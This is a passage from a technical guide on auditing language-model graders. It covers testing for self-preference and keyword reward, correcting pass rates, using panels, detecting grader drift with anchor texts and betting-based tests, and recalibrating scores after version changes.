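Grader A passes 18% of its own model's failed answers and 9% of the students', a difference of 9 points. Graders B and C also pass model A's failed answers 2 points more often than the students', so model A's mistakes are probably a little harder to spot. Subtracting those 2 points leaves 7 as a sign of self-preference. Grader B's difference is 4 points, and there is no reason to reduce it based on the other two graders' results.

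The comparison is still unfair to grader A if model A fails only the hardest questions while students fail easy ones too. The auditor can avoid this by comparing answers that fail the same criterion of the same question. Pombal and colleagues did so with 8,794 medical criteria that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers 1.46 times as often as Claude's, compared with 1.52 times when each model's failures were counted separately. The difficulty of the criteria therefore explained little of GPT-5's preference, although the reference verdicts came from a panel of models and may contain errors.

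Matching by quality can also reveal a preference that the simple comparison misses. When Pombal and colleagues compared each grader's texts only with those of similarly good models, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, while Qwen 3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95.

A grader may also favor its own answers without being biased toward them, because it doesn't know the correct answer. Auditors should use the matched control by Roytburg and colleagues to check for this. If the grader still prefers its own wrong answer to another model's, human raters should confirm that the other wrong answer isn't plainly worse. Some pairs should also contain the same mistake, so that the grader's agreement with its own mistake can't explain the preference.

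The test should check whether a grader favours its own text and also whether it favours other models' text. On equally good answers, Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own text whichever answer was shown first in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models that Yang, Hu and colleagues tested, eight clearly favoured their own answers and nine clearly favoured other models'.

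### How many pairs a test needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how much the differences vary from pair to pair:

pairs needed = 7.84 × (standard deviation of the differences / smallest difference)²

The factor 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% threshold. It is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

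An auditor can take the standard deviation from a small pilot or from earlier studies. Roytburg and colleagues divided the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Working backwards from their results for Qwen2.5-7B gives a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, both for 29 wrong answers in mathematics and for 543 weaker translations. With that figure, the formula gives:

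| Smallest difference to detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---:|
| 20 points | 18 |
| 10 points | 71 |
| 5 points | 283 |
| 2 points | 1,764 |

Each pair in this test requires a question that the grader itself got wrong. A grader that fails one question in ten needs about 710 questions to produce 71 pairs, and more if no other model failed some of the questions it got wrong. Strong graders are therefore the hardest to audit. Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 usable wrong answers on the 500 problems of MATH500. If the standard deviation is 30 points, a sample of 20 would reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more. Harder questions produce more wrong answers, but the test then measures the grader's behaviour on hard questions.

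When each text simply passes or fails, the calculation uses the share of pairs in which the two verdicts differ:

pairs needed = 7.84 × (share of differing pairs − difference²) / difference²

Suppose an auditor grades the same answers before and after a rewrite, expects the verdict to change in 20% of them, and wants to detect a 5-point rise in the pass rate. The auditor needs 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 620 answers. If the two groups contained different answers, with pass rates of 60% and 65%, the auditor would need about 1,470 in each. The paired design needs fewer because differences in difficulty between answers cancel out.

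These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same question usually aren't. Yang, Hu and colleagues had 1,311 pairs for LongCat-Flash-Chat from 100 questions, so they resampled whole questions to calculate the uncertainty. An auditor with a fixed budget usually learns more from new questions than from extra criteria or repeated calls on the old ones.

### The same content in another style

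To test whether a grader prefers model-styled writing, the auditor starts with student answers. The grader's own model, an unrelated model and a human editor each rewrite every answer. Each rewrite must keep all the claims, including the wrong ones, and roughly the original length. Length needs particular care because Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference grew with text length in both programming and medical tasks.

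Human markers then score all four versions without knowing who wrote them, and the grader scores each version in a separate call. These average scores are invented:

| Version | Human markers | Grader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Student's original | 60 | 60 |
| Human editor | 63 | 63 |
| Unrelated model | 63 | 68 |
| Grader's own model | 63 | 71 |

All three rewrites made the answers slightly clearer, and the human markers gave each of them 3 more points. The grader raised the score of the unrelated model's version by 5 points more than the markers did, which suggests a preference for model-styled writing. It gave its own model's version 3 points more than the unrelated model's.

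The rewriting model may have corrected a mistake or supplied a missing step, so a person should compare the claims in each pair and remove any pair in which they differ. Wrong answers are especially useful because polishing them should raise their scores very little.

The last 3 points could mean that the grader's own model rewrites better in a way the markers overlooked. A second grader, running on the unrelated model, can help to settle this. If each grader scores its own model's version higher, self-preference is the likely cause. If both score the same version higher, that version probably has some quality that both graders reward, and people then need to decide whether they should value it too.

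### Terms without reasoning, and reasoning without terms

The test for keyword reward needs four versions of an answer. Suppose an economics exam asks why a legal limit on rents, set below the market rate, causes a shortage of flats. The scores are invented:

| Version | Answer | Human markers | Grader |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | Rents are an important issue in many cities, and people disagree about them. | 0 | 0 |
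| Terms only | A rent limit involves equilibrium, supply, elasticity and excess demand. | 5 | 30 |
| Reasoning only | Cheap flats attract more tenants, but some owners stop letting because it no longer pays. So there are not enough flats to go round. | 85 | 70 |
| Both | Below the equilibrium rent, tenants want more flats and owners supply fewer, which leaves excess demand. | 90 | 90 |

The grader gives the list of terms 25 points more than the human markers do, and the plain explanation 15 points less. A grader can have either fault without the other. A regression on keyword density in ordinary answers can suggest the same faults, but it can't show that the terms caused the difference.

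A high score for the list may have other causes. The rubric may require only a mention, in which case the auditor should correct the rubric first. The grader may also give some credit for any technical language. The auditor can test for this with a fifth version that uses terms from another part of economics, such as "inflation, tariffs and exchange rates". If that version also earns 30 points, the expected keywords aren't the cause.

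A sixth version uses the right terms in a false explanation, for example that a rent limit creates excess demand by making owners supply more flats. A grader that checks the reasoning should give it little or no credit.

The auditor should check that the plain explanation leaves out only the technical vocabulary. Someone who puts "elasticity" into everyday words can easily drop the idea that supply responds to price. Human markers will usually notice such an omission, so the sign of keyword reward is the gap between their score and the grader's, not a low score from the grader alone. The test should cover dozens of questions, since a single badly worded rubric could produce the whole effect.

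### Correcting pass rates by author

If a grader makes errors at a known rate, its overall pass rate can be corrected without changing the grader. The correction needs two figures from the labelled sample. Sensitivity is the share of good texts that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad texts that it fails. The observed pass rate combines correct passes and false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

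Solving for the true rate gives:

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a grader marks texts by its own model and by another system, and 60% of each system's texts deserve to pass (all figures are invented). Its sensitivity is 0.95 for both. Its specificity is 0.90 for the other system's texts but 0.80 for its own model's, so it wrongly passes 10% of the other system's failures and 20% of its own model's. The observed pass rate is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 61% for the other system and 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 65% for the grader's own model.

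An auditor who pools the two sets of labels finds an average specificity of 0.85. The table compares this pooled correction with a separate one for each system:

| | Other system | Grader's own model | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Observed pass rate | 61% | 65% | 4 points |
| Pooled correction | (0.61 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 57.5% | (0.65 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 62.5% | 5 points |
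| Separate corrections | (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 60% | (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 60% | 0 |

The pooled correction widens the false gap from 4 points to 5, because it subtracts the same amount from both rates and then divides both by 0.80. Any pooled correction will widen the gap if the grader makes errors but does better than chance. The separate corrections remove the false gap, whether the lower specificity comes from self-preference or from mistakes that are harder to spot.

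Correcting the grader's results adds uncertainty. Suppose people labelled 200 texts by each system, of which 120 passed and 80 failed, and the grader marked 2,000 more by each. The specificity of 0.80 is then estimated from only 80 failed texts. After the separate corrections, the gap between the two systems has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, twice the bias the auditor set out to remove. Comparing only the human labels would give a margin of about 10 points. Halving the 8-point margin would take four times as many human-labelled texts and four times as many grader-marked texts.

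The correction also becomes unstable when a grader is poor. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of 1 point in the observed rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected rate. The corrected rate can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a grader this poor needs replacing.

The labelled texts must resemble the texts that the grader will mark. If a new release of a system makes subtler mistakes than the old one, the grader will miss more of them, and the specificity measured on the old release will be too high. An auditor who adjusted the grader's prompt until it worked well on the labelled texts needs a fresh labelled sample for the correction, because the grader will look more accurate on the old sample than it is.

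Even a good correction applies only to the average. It can show that the grader passed too many texts by its own model, but not which ones, so it doesn't help a student whose essay the grader wrongly failed.

### Excluding related graders and using panels

Self-preference can't affect a ranking if no grader marks its own model's text, but the auditor also has to keep graders from marking text by related models. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrongly passed faulty programs 11.9 times as often when they came from GPT-oss-120B as when they came from unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed GPT-5's faulty programs 9.0 times as often as those of unrelated models, compared with 6.0 times for its own. Part of this is probably because the mistakes were hard to spot.

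Excluding graders related to the system being graded can create a new problem if each system then gets different graders. A system related to the strictest grader would gain an advantage because that grader would not score it. It is safer to choose graders unrelated to any of the systems, or to adjust for each grader's severity first.

When no such graders exist, a panel limits the influence of each member. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five graders from different developers. The table gives each member's self-preference ratio and the panel's ratio for that member's texts:

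| Panel member | IFEval: alone → panel | LiveCodeBench: alone → panel |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 → 1.10 | 20.15 → 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 1.78 → 1.29 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 → 1.19 | 0.83 → 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 → 0.97 | 1.34 → 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 → 1.08 | 1.03 → 0.41 |

On LiveCodeBench, the panel clearly lowered the ratio for every member except Qwen. On IFEval, chance could explain each of the changes.

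GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18 can't come from its own vote alone, since a faulty program needs three votes to pass and at least two must come from unrelated graders. The panel's ratio was highest for GPT-5 and lowest for Gemma and Llama, so much of GPT-5's ratio is probably due to the difficulty of spotting a strong model's mistakes. For the same reason, Gemma's ratio of 0.41 doesn't mean the panel was biased against it.

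The graders also made some of the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most graders share. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that every model's program had failed, so any pass from a grader was an error. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.15 for these programming tests and 0.31 for a smaller set of instructions in IFEval.

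It is less clear how to choose a panel's members. Pombal and colleagues conclude that using accurate graders reduces a panel's self-preference most, and that mixing model families helps less. But their regression uses the average of the members' individual self-preference ratios instead of the ratio for the majority verdict. Panels with more accurate members also had higher average ratios. So the analysis doesn't show which panels reduce self-preference most.

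A panel of graders can't remove a bias that all its members share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2,500 responses by 25 models, and 151 people rated 300 of those responses. No grader rated a model by its own developer. The panel's average wordiness rating for each model correlated with the model's word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. People seem to distinguish needless elaboration from length, while all three graders may rely on length.

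But noise in the human ratings could explain much of that gap. Contreras estimated the reliability of the human wordiness scores at only 0.31, on a scale where 1 means no random error. Dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31, the standard correction for such noise, gives 0.79, which is close to the graders' 0.87. Laurito and colleagues' test of product descriptions is stronger evidence of a shared bias, because most people didn't share the models' preference for GPT-4's versions.

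Contreras also points out that neither high agreement between graders nor swapping the order of the texts can rule out a shared bias. Both checks compare graders with graders, so an audit needs human labels even when the graders all agree.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A common remedy is to have the grader reason step by step before it gives a verdict. Three studies reached different conclusions about whether this reduces self-preference. The results of Chen, Wei and colleagues and of Roytburg and colleagues are for MATH500, and those of Pombal and colleagues are for IFEval:

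| Study | Measure | Grader | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Votes for its own wrong answer | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 19.3% |
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Votes for its own wrong answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 22.8% |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Excess over other models' wrong answers, in points | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 18.9 |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Excess over other models' wrong answers, in points | Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | −7.3 |
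| Pombal and colleagues | Ratio of false passes, own to unrelated | GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.60 |
| Pombal and colleagues | Ratio of false passes, own to unrelated | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.63 |

The table compares low and high reasoning effort for GPT-5, and the default setting and high effort for Claude. GPT-5's change is much smaller than its margin of error. At low effort, Claude's ratio was already 1.56 and its accuracy had risen from 84% to 92%, which suggests that it reasoned little or not at all by default.

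Reasoning can make a grader more accurate without making it fairer, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose reasoning lowers a grader's false-pass rate from 10% to 6% for its own texts and from 10% to 4% for other models' texts (invented figures). The grader makes fewer errors on both, but the ratio of the first rate to the second rises from 1.0 to 1.5, and the difference between them rises from 0 to 2 percentage points.

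With reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B became much better at rejecting other models' wrong answers in Roytburg and colleagues' study, but hardly better at rejecting its own. Without reasoning, it picked its own wrong answers 49.7% of the time and other models' 40.3% of the time. With reasoning, the rates were 46.6% and 27.7%. The comparison isn't exact, because the rates without reasoning are based on 29 wrong answers and those with reasoning on 148.

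The two studies still disagree widely on how much reasoning reduces the same model's votes for its own wrong answers. Their different scoring methods may explain part of the gap. When the grader picked different answers in the two orders, Chen, Wei and colleagues counted a tie, not a vote for the grader's own answer. Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two orders, which gives the grader's own answer about half a vote in such cases. If reasoning made the verdicts depend more on the order, the first measure would fall sharply while the second would barely change.

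Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length voted for their own wrong answers even less often. Qwen2.5-32B did so in 71.0% of cases without reasoning and 56.2% with ordinary reasoning, compared with 34.6% for a long-reasoning model built on it. Because the long-reasoning model is a different model judging its own, different answers, longer reasoning may not explain the drop from 56.2% to 34.6%.

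An auditor can avoid most of this confusion by reporting how often the grader passes texts that should fail, with and without reasoning, separately for its own texts and other models' texts. If reasoning lowers both rates equally, it is worth using but leaves the grader's preference for its own texts unchanged.

### Changing the criteria or the model

Graders can favor their own answers more on some rubric criteria than on others. In Pombal and colleagues' medical tests, they were especially lenient on criteria that describe a fault, such as giving inaccurate information. They were also more lenient on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy, and comparatively strict on whether an answer followed instructions.

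The results from Pombal and colleagues suggest replacing vague or negative criteria with specific positive ones. For example, "Fails to explain when the problem is urgent" could become "Tells the patient to call an ambulance if the chest pain spreads to the arm". But they compared different criteria, not different wordings of the same one. The negative criteria may concern subjects that are harder to judge, and rewording them would then change little. An auditor should grade the same labelled texts with both wordings before adopting the new one.

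Removing the criteria that graders disagree on most also lowered self-preference in IFEval. In a medical rubric, however, those may be the criteria on tone and judgement, and removing them would narrow what the score measures.

Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when a grader checked each criterion in a separate call than when it received the whole list at once, so separating the criteria isn't a remedy. They suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a grader to explain away a failure in its own text.

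In pairwise comparison, splitting the decision looks more promising. Yang, Hu and colleagues had graders choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer with the majority of the five choices won. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among models with a marked bias. How much of the improvement came from the split is unclear, because the new method may also have changed the format. The paper describes the original method in one place as a single choice between two answers and in another as separate scores for each answer.

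Activation steering changes a model's internal values instead of its prompt. While the model processes a text, software adds a fixed pattern to those values to push the model away from a behaviour. Researchers can find the pattern by comparing the values in cases with and without the behaviour. The method requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely provide.

Pombal and colleagues suggest steering as a possible remedy but didn't test it. Roytburg and colleagues warn that it depends on choosing the right examples. Many of the cases in which a grader chooses its own wrong answer will reflect uncertainty rather than self-preference, so steering based on all of them could suppress something other than self-preference. The examples should come from questions on which the grader preferred its own wrong answer to the correct one but rejected another model's wrong answer.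 A steered grader is in effect a new grader, so it needs the full audit again, including the tests for keywords and style.

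## Detecting a changed grader in use

Suppose a company uses a grader to score its customer-service chatbot, and the average score falls from 82 to 76 in a month. The chatbot may have got worse, or the grader may have become stricter. If the company guesses wrong, it might withdraw a chatbot that was working well, or blame the grader and ignore a real decline.

A fixed anchor set separates the two explanations. Before monitoring begins, the company sets aside some texts, ideally with human scores, and saves the grader's scores for them. It then has the current grader mark the same texts again at intervals. Nothing that happens to the chatbot can affect these texts, so if their scores change by more than chance, the grading has changed. The averages below are invented:

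| What happened | New answers | Anchors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing (the month before) | 82 | 74 |
| Only the chatbot got worse | 76 | 74 |
| Only the grader became stricter | 76 | 68 |
| Both | 76 | 72 |

In the last row, the anchors lost 2 points and the new answers lost 6, so about 4 points of the fall come from the chatbot. This subtraction assumes that the stricter grader takes the same number of points off both kinds of text.

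### Version records and canary texts

Anchor scores show that the grading changed, but not why. The company should therefore store the full model name, the prompt, the sampling settings and the raw reply with every score. It can then check, for example, whether the anchor scores fell on the day a colleague edited the rubric.

Pinning a version by its dated name gives only partial protection because the provider can still change the system behind the name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that sent short requests to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) every hour for over four months and tracked the probabilities of a single token. The test found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers declined to give details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly.

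That method needs token probabilities, which many endpoints don't return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a cheap alternative that works without them and tests it on 131 endpoints. Either method can detect that a model has changed, but not whether its grades have changed.

A provider can also withdraw a pinned version, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study. AWS's documentation page *Claude Sonnet 4* gives 14 October 2026 as the model's end of life on Amazon's platform, after which every request fails. A user who hasn't saved a version's anchor scores before its end of life can't compare it with its successor.

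The 12 essays that revealed the withdrawal were canary texts, a small fixed set that the grader marks regularly with random sampling turned off. They were mainly meant to catch a model that still answers but grades differently. This doesn't require human scores, but the grader has to mark the canary texts throughout the whole period. Sunkavalli had only one complete set of canary grades for Sonnet 4, from less than three minutes before the model graded its last Portuguese essay, so those grades can't show whether it had changed earlier.

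One changed canary grade is weak evidence that the grader has changed, because even with random sampling turned off, only one of the 11 remaining graders gave exactly the same scores every time.

### Comparing old and new scores in pairs

The simplest way to measure a change is to have the current grader mark the anchors again and subtract each text's old score from its new one. A paired t-test compares the average difference with its uncertainty:

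t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of texts)

A result above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the usual 5% threshold. As in a paired audit, differences in quality between essays cancel out.

Suppose a new version marks essays 19 points lower on average on a 1,000-point scale, and the differences have a standard deviation of 50. With 20 essays, t is typically 19 / (50/√20) = 1.7, so the test will usually miss the change. With 100 essays, t is typically 3.8, and the test will nearly always find it. The sample-size formula for paired audits gives about 54 essays for an 80% chance of finding it.

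Sunkavalli tested this monitor on the five upgrades in the essay study by repeatedly drawing anchors from the existing scores, each the average of three gradings. With 20 essays, it detected four of the five shifts, each in at least 86% of draws. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays. When the version hadn't changed, the monitor raised a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time, as expected at a 5% threshold.

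The number of anchors needed depends on how unevenly the new version changes the marks. The standard deviation of the differences ranged from 47 to 104 points across the five upgrades. By the same formula, detecting a 19-point shift would take 48 essays at the low end of that range and 235 at the high end. A set of 20 is enough if only large shifts would change a decision, so a school should first decide how small a shift would matter to its students.

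Monitoring agreement with human marks is less efficient. A monitor that used weighted kappa detected the 133-point shift between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 in 77% of draws of 20 essays and 93% of draws of 50. Weighted kappa also can't show whether the new version is stricter or more lenient.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The 5% threshold applies to a single test, and a planned upgrade requires only one. A school that tests every month risks a false alarm each time. If the 12 tests in a year were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

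The same problem arises when someone keeps adding data and retesting the accumulated total, because each test is another chance for random variation to cross the fixed threshold. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), five tests at a nominal 5% threshold gave false alarms in 16.5% of runs. With 100 tests, the figure in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) was 37.6%.

If the school knows how many tests it will run, it can divide the threshold by that number. For 12 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/12, or about 0.004. With 20 essays, t then has to exceed about 3.3 instead of 2.1, so the monitor will miss more of the smaller shifts. This correction doesn't work for a grader that marks texts every day with no end date, because the total number of tests isn't known in advance.

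*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes another approach, which treats evidence as the winnings from a series of bets. The user can check the winnings at any time and stop or continue for any reason without invalidating the result. In the same two simulations, methods of this kind had false alarm rates of about 3% and 2%.

### Betting that the grader has changed

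In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) uses such bets to monitor a grader. The system has 200 anchors with human scores. After every fifth new text, the current grader marks one anchor, picked at random. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the system first calculates how far the grader is from the human score:

gap = (grader's score − human score + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means the grader agrees with people, and a larger gap means it was more lenient than they were. The baseline is the original grader's average gap over all the anchors. The grader doesn't have to agree with people, because one that is always slightly lenient will stay at its own baseline.

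The system starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the grader has become stricter. Each regraded anchor changes the wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + stake × (baseline − gap)]

The stake depends only on earlier anchors, and a cap keeps the wealth from falling below zero. If the grader hasn't changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, so the bet has no expected profit. If the grader has become stricter, the gap tends to be below the baseline and the wealth grows. A second bet with the sign reversed tests for a more lenient grader.

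Suppose the original grader scored the anchors 0.10 above the human scores on average, which makes the baseline 0.55. A new version scores each anchor 0.05 below the human score, which makes each gap 0.475. With a stake of 1, each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1 + (0.55 − 0.475) = 1.075. The wealth passes 2 after 10 anchors and 100 after 64. The gap varies across real texts, so the wealth would rise and fall along the way.

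In a fair game, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. *Interactive rank testing by betting* (2020) gives the general rule that a player is unlikely to get rich in a fair game, however much they bet. Li's system makes 10 bets, one in each direction for each of five criteria, and raises an alarm when the wealth from any of them reaches 100. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%. This is higher than the usual 5% for a single test, but it covers the whole period of monitoring.

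The guarantee requires an exact baseline. Li ran the experiments on saved scores, so an unchanged grader always gave an anchor the same score. In real use, scores vary from call to call and the measured baseline contains some error. The system could eventually win by betting on that error and raise a false alarm. Averaging several gradings of each anchor at the start would reduce this risk.

### Product or grader

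A second set of bets monitors the product. A cheap grader marks every new text, and the main grader marks 30% of them. For each criterion and topic, the system bets that the main grader's average has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level. A stricter grader could also trigger this alarm, so the system waits to see whether the anchors raise one too:

| Product alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
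|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change |
| No | Yes | The grader changed |
| Yes | Earlier, or within the waiting period | The grader changed |
| Yes | After the waiting period, or never | The product got worse |

If the waiting period is 300 texts and the product alarm comes at text 700, an anchor alarm at text 900 means the grader changed. If the product has changed too, the verdict is still a changed grader, because the grader's scores are no longer a reliable measure of the product. The team then has to recalibrate the grader and check the product again.

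Li tested the system on simulated streams of 1,200 answers by AI assistants, with a change after the first 300. In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the main grader. Li calls this a silent version change, although Flash and Pro are different product lines. Flash was more lenient on most criteria, by up to 0.07. The number of runs in which the system detected the change depended heavily on the anchors:

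| Number of anchors | How often the grader marks one | Detected, assistant answers | Detected, summaries |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 50 | After every 20th text | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | After every 8th text | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | After every 5th text | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Two of the 60 detections in the last row were probably due to chance, because another comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of 97%, and the system also raised two false alarms in 60 unchanged streams. The median delay was about 500 texts. The system never attributed this change to the product, but this was an easy case because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and the new grader was more lenient.

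The harder test kept the same model but gave it the stricter prompt. In half of the 120 runs, the product also got worse. With a waiting period of 300 texts, the system correctly identified the changed grader in 110 runs and attributed the change to the product in the other 10. With a waiting period of 50, it was right in 91 runs. On summaries, it was right in all 120 runs with the 300-text period, because the strict prompt lowered the scores more and a larger change is easier to detect.

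Too few anchors can be misleading. Li lowered the grader's scores by 0.25 and used only 50 anchors, with one after every 20th text and a waiting period of 50. The product alarm usually came long before the anchor alarm, and the system attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the grader had changed.

Li compared the bets with a rolling z-test. After every regraded anchor, this test checks the average gap over a recent window against the baseline, using a 5% threshold each time. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams of assistant answers, compared with 3% for the bets. The z-test detected real changes sooner, with a median delay of 130 texts for the switch to Flash, but a team that gets so many false alarms will soon ignore them. A classical change detector that Li tuned on unchanged streams kept false alarms to 8%, but detected the switch to Flash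 only 8% of the time.

The full system costs about 64% as much as having the main grader mark every text, or 68% to 71% with the waiting period of 300. The anchors account for 20 percentage points of that. Regrading 240 anchors in a stream of 1,200 texts costs about 37 cents at Li's prices. Having three people score each of 200 anchors would cost $500 to $750 at the rates Yang, Hu and colleagues estimated.

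The system is better at detecting a changed grader than a decline in the product. In 60 runs with assistant answers where only the product got worse, it detected the decline in 41, missed it in 17 and wrongly attributed it to the grader in two. A configuration that cost 21% as much missed most declines.

### A test before switching versions

A team that plans an upgrade can compare the versions before the new one marks anything important. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls, in which both versions grade the same anchors. Their 48 anchors were 12 sound research proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The test asks three questions in a fixed order:

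| Question | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new version still tell texts apart? | It gives over half the texts the same score, or separates sound from flawed texts by less than 0.30 standard deviations (SD) | Don't use it |
| Has the order of the texts changed? | The two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself in a repeat run | Regrade everything, or keep the old version |
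| Has the general level changed? | The versions make different accept-or-reject decisions on over 10% of texts | Recalibrate |

The order matters because recalibration is the easiest remedy but doesn't fix the first two problems. A team that looked at the average score first could recalibrate a grader that no longer distinguishes good texts from bad ones.

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after they had seen most of their results for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, so they tried them on a new upgrade, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter on the anchors, but still separated sound from flawed proposals by 3.11 SD. The two versions made different decisions on 12.5% of the anchors, and the test result was a recommendation to recalibrate.

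Both versions then graded 220 other proposals. The shift was 0.73 SD, larger than estimated from the anchors, and the versions disagreed on 33% of decisions. Recalibration with the anchors cut the disagreement to 19%. It couldn't change which proposals were in the top 30%, because converting every score by the same rule leaves their order unchanged.

But in the new trial, the team applied only the thresholds for separation and for different decisions, and didn't check whether the two versions ranked texts in the same order. On the anchors, the rank agreement between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, lower than each version's agreement with itself (0.89 for GPT-5.4 and 0.92 for GPT-5.5). Under the full test, the team should have regraded everything or kept the old version. The trial therefore supports the claim that recalibration helps with a pass mark, but not the claim that following the full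 test leads to the right decision.

A second trial examined a hypothetical switch from DeepSeek's V4 Flash to its V4 Pro. V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient, their decisions differed in 16.7% of cases, and the test result was again a recommendation to recalibrate. Zhang and Yang didn't check that recommendation on a larger set of proposals.

Results near a threshold also need a larger sample. Disagreement on six of 48 anchor proposals is 12.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 25%, which includes the 10% threshold. Clearer cases need fewer anchors. About 24 were enough to reproduce the full verdict for Qwen and Gemma in at least 94% of random draws.

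Mistral's new version gave nearly every proposal the same score, but the separation between sound and flawed texts was an unreliable warning, falling below 0.30 in only about half of the resampled anchor sets. The share of identical scores was a much clearer warning because it was far above its threshold. A team should check both measures.

### What recalibration repairs

Recalibration adjusts one version's scores to match another version's scores or human marks. The simplest form adds or subtracts the average difference on the anchors.

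Correcting a grader with human-marked essays works well for averages. After Sunkavalli corrected Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 with 100 such essays each, the 133-point drop between them shrank to an average of 0.1 points. In a single use of the correction, the remaining error would be within 13 points 95% of the time.

Individual marks improve much less. Averaged over the graders, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 to 160 points with 100 anchors. Ten anchors had already brought it down to 167, so adding hundreds more wouldn't help much. The error has two parts, and recalibration removes only the first:

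typical error² = offset² + remaining error²

Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points and marked 189 points too low on average. Even if the school knew this offset exactly and corrected for it, the typical error would still be √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points.

Even after recalibration, many students near a pass mark would get the wrong result. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After recalibration, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, or 26% wrong results in total. The human marks also contain errors, which may account for some of these cases.

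A more elaborate conversion doesn't necessarily do better. Fitting a straight line to the anchors lowered the typical error to 154 points, which is too close to 160 to show a real advantage. Matching percentiles gave a typical error of 178 points, because it fitted chance features of the 100 anchors.

A single offset is also the wrong correction if a grader's severity depends on the quality of the text. Sunkavalli's graders marked the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points too high on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, since essays are often in the top fifth because their human marks were too generous. To avoid the artefact, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's marks and compared the graders' marks with a second rater's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed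 in the other.

Converting scores from one version to another can't restore a ranking that has changed. Zhang and Yang fitted the best straight line from old to new scores on 220 proposals. For both Qwen and Gemma, it reduced the spread of the differences between versions by less than 8%. If individual scores matter, the team has to regrade all the texts with one version. If the new version's scores have bunched together, regrading with it won't help, and the team needs the old version, another model or a prompt that works.

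Recalibrating with a single offset also does not remove the grader's preference for particular authors, so the separate corrections for each source of texts are still needed.

### Anchors that stop being representative

Badly chosen anchors can make recalibration worse than doing nothing. Zhang and Yang first fitted their conversion for Gemma to 24 anchors, all of which the old version had scored between 6 and 8. The result was:

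new score = 2.5 × old score − 11.67

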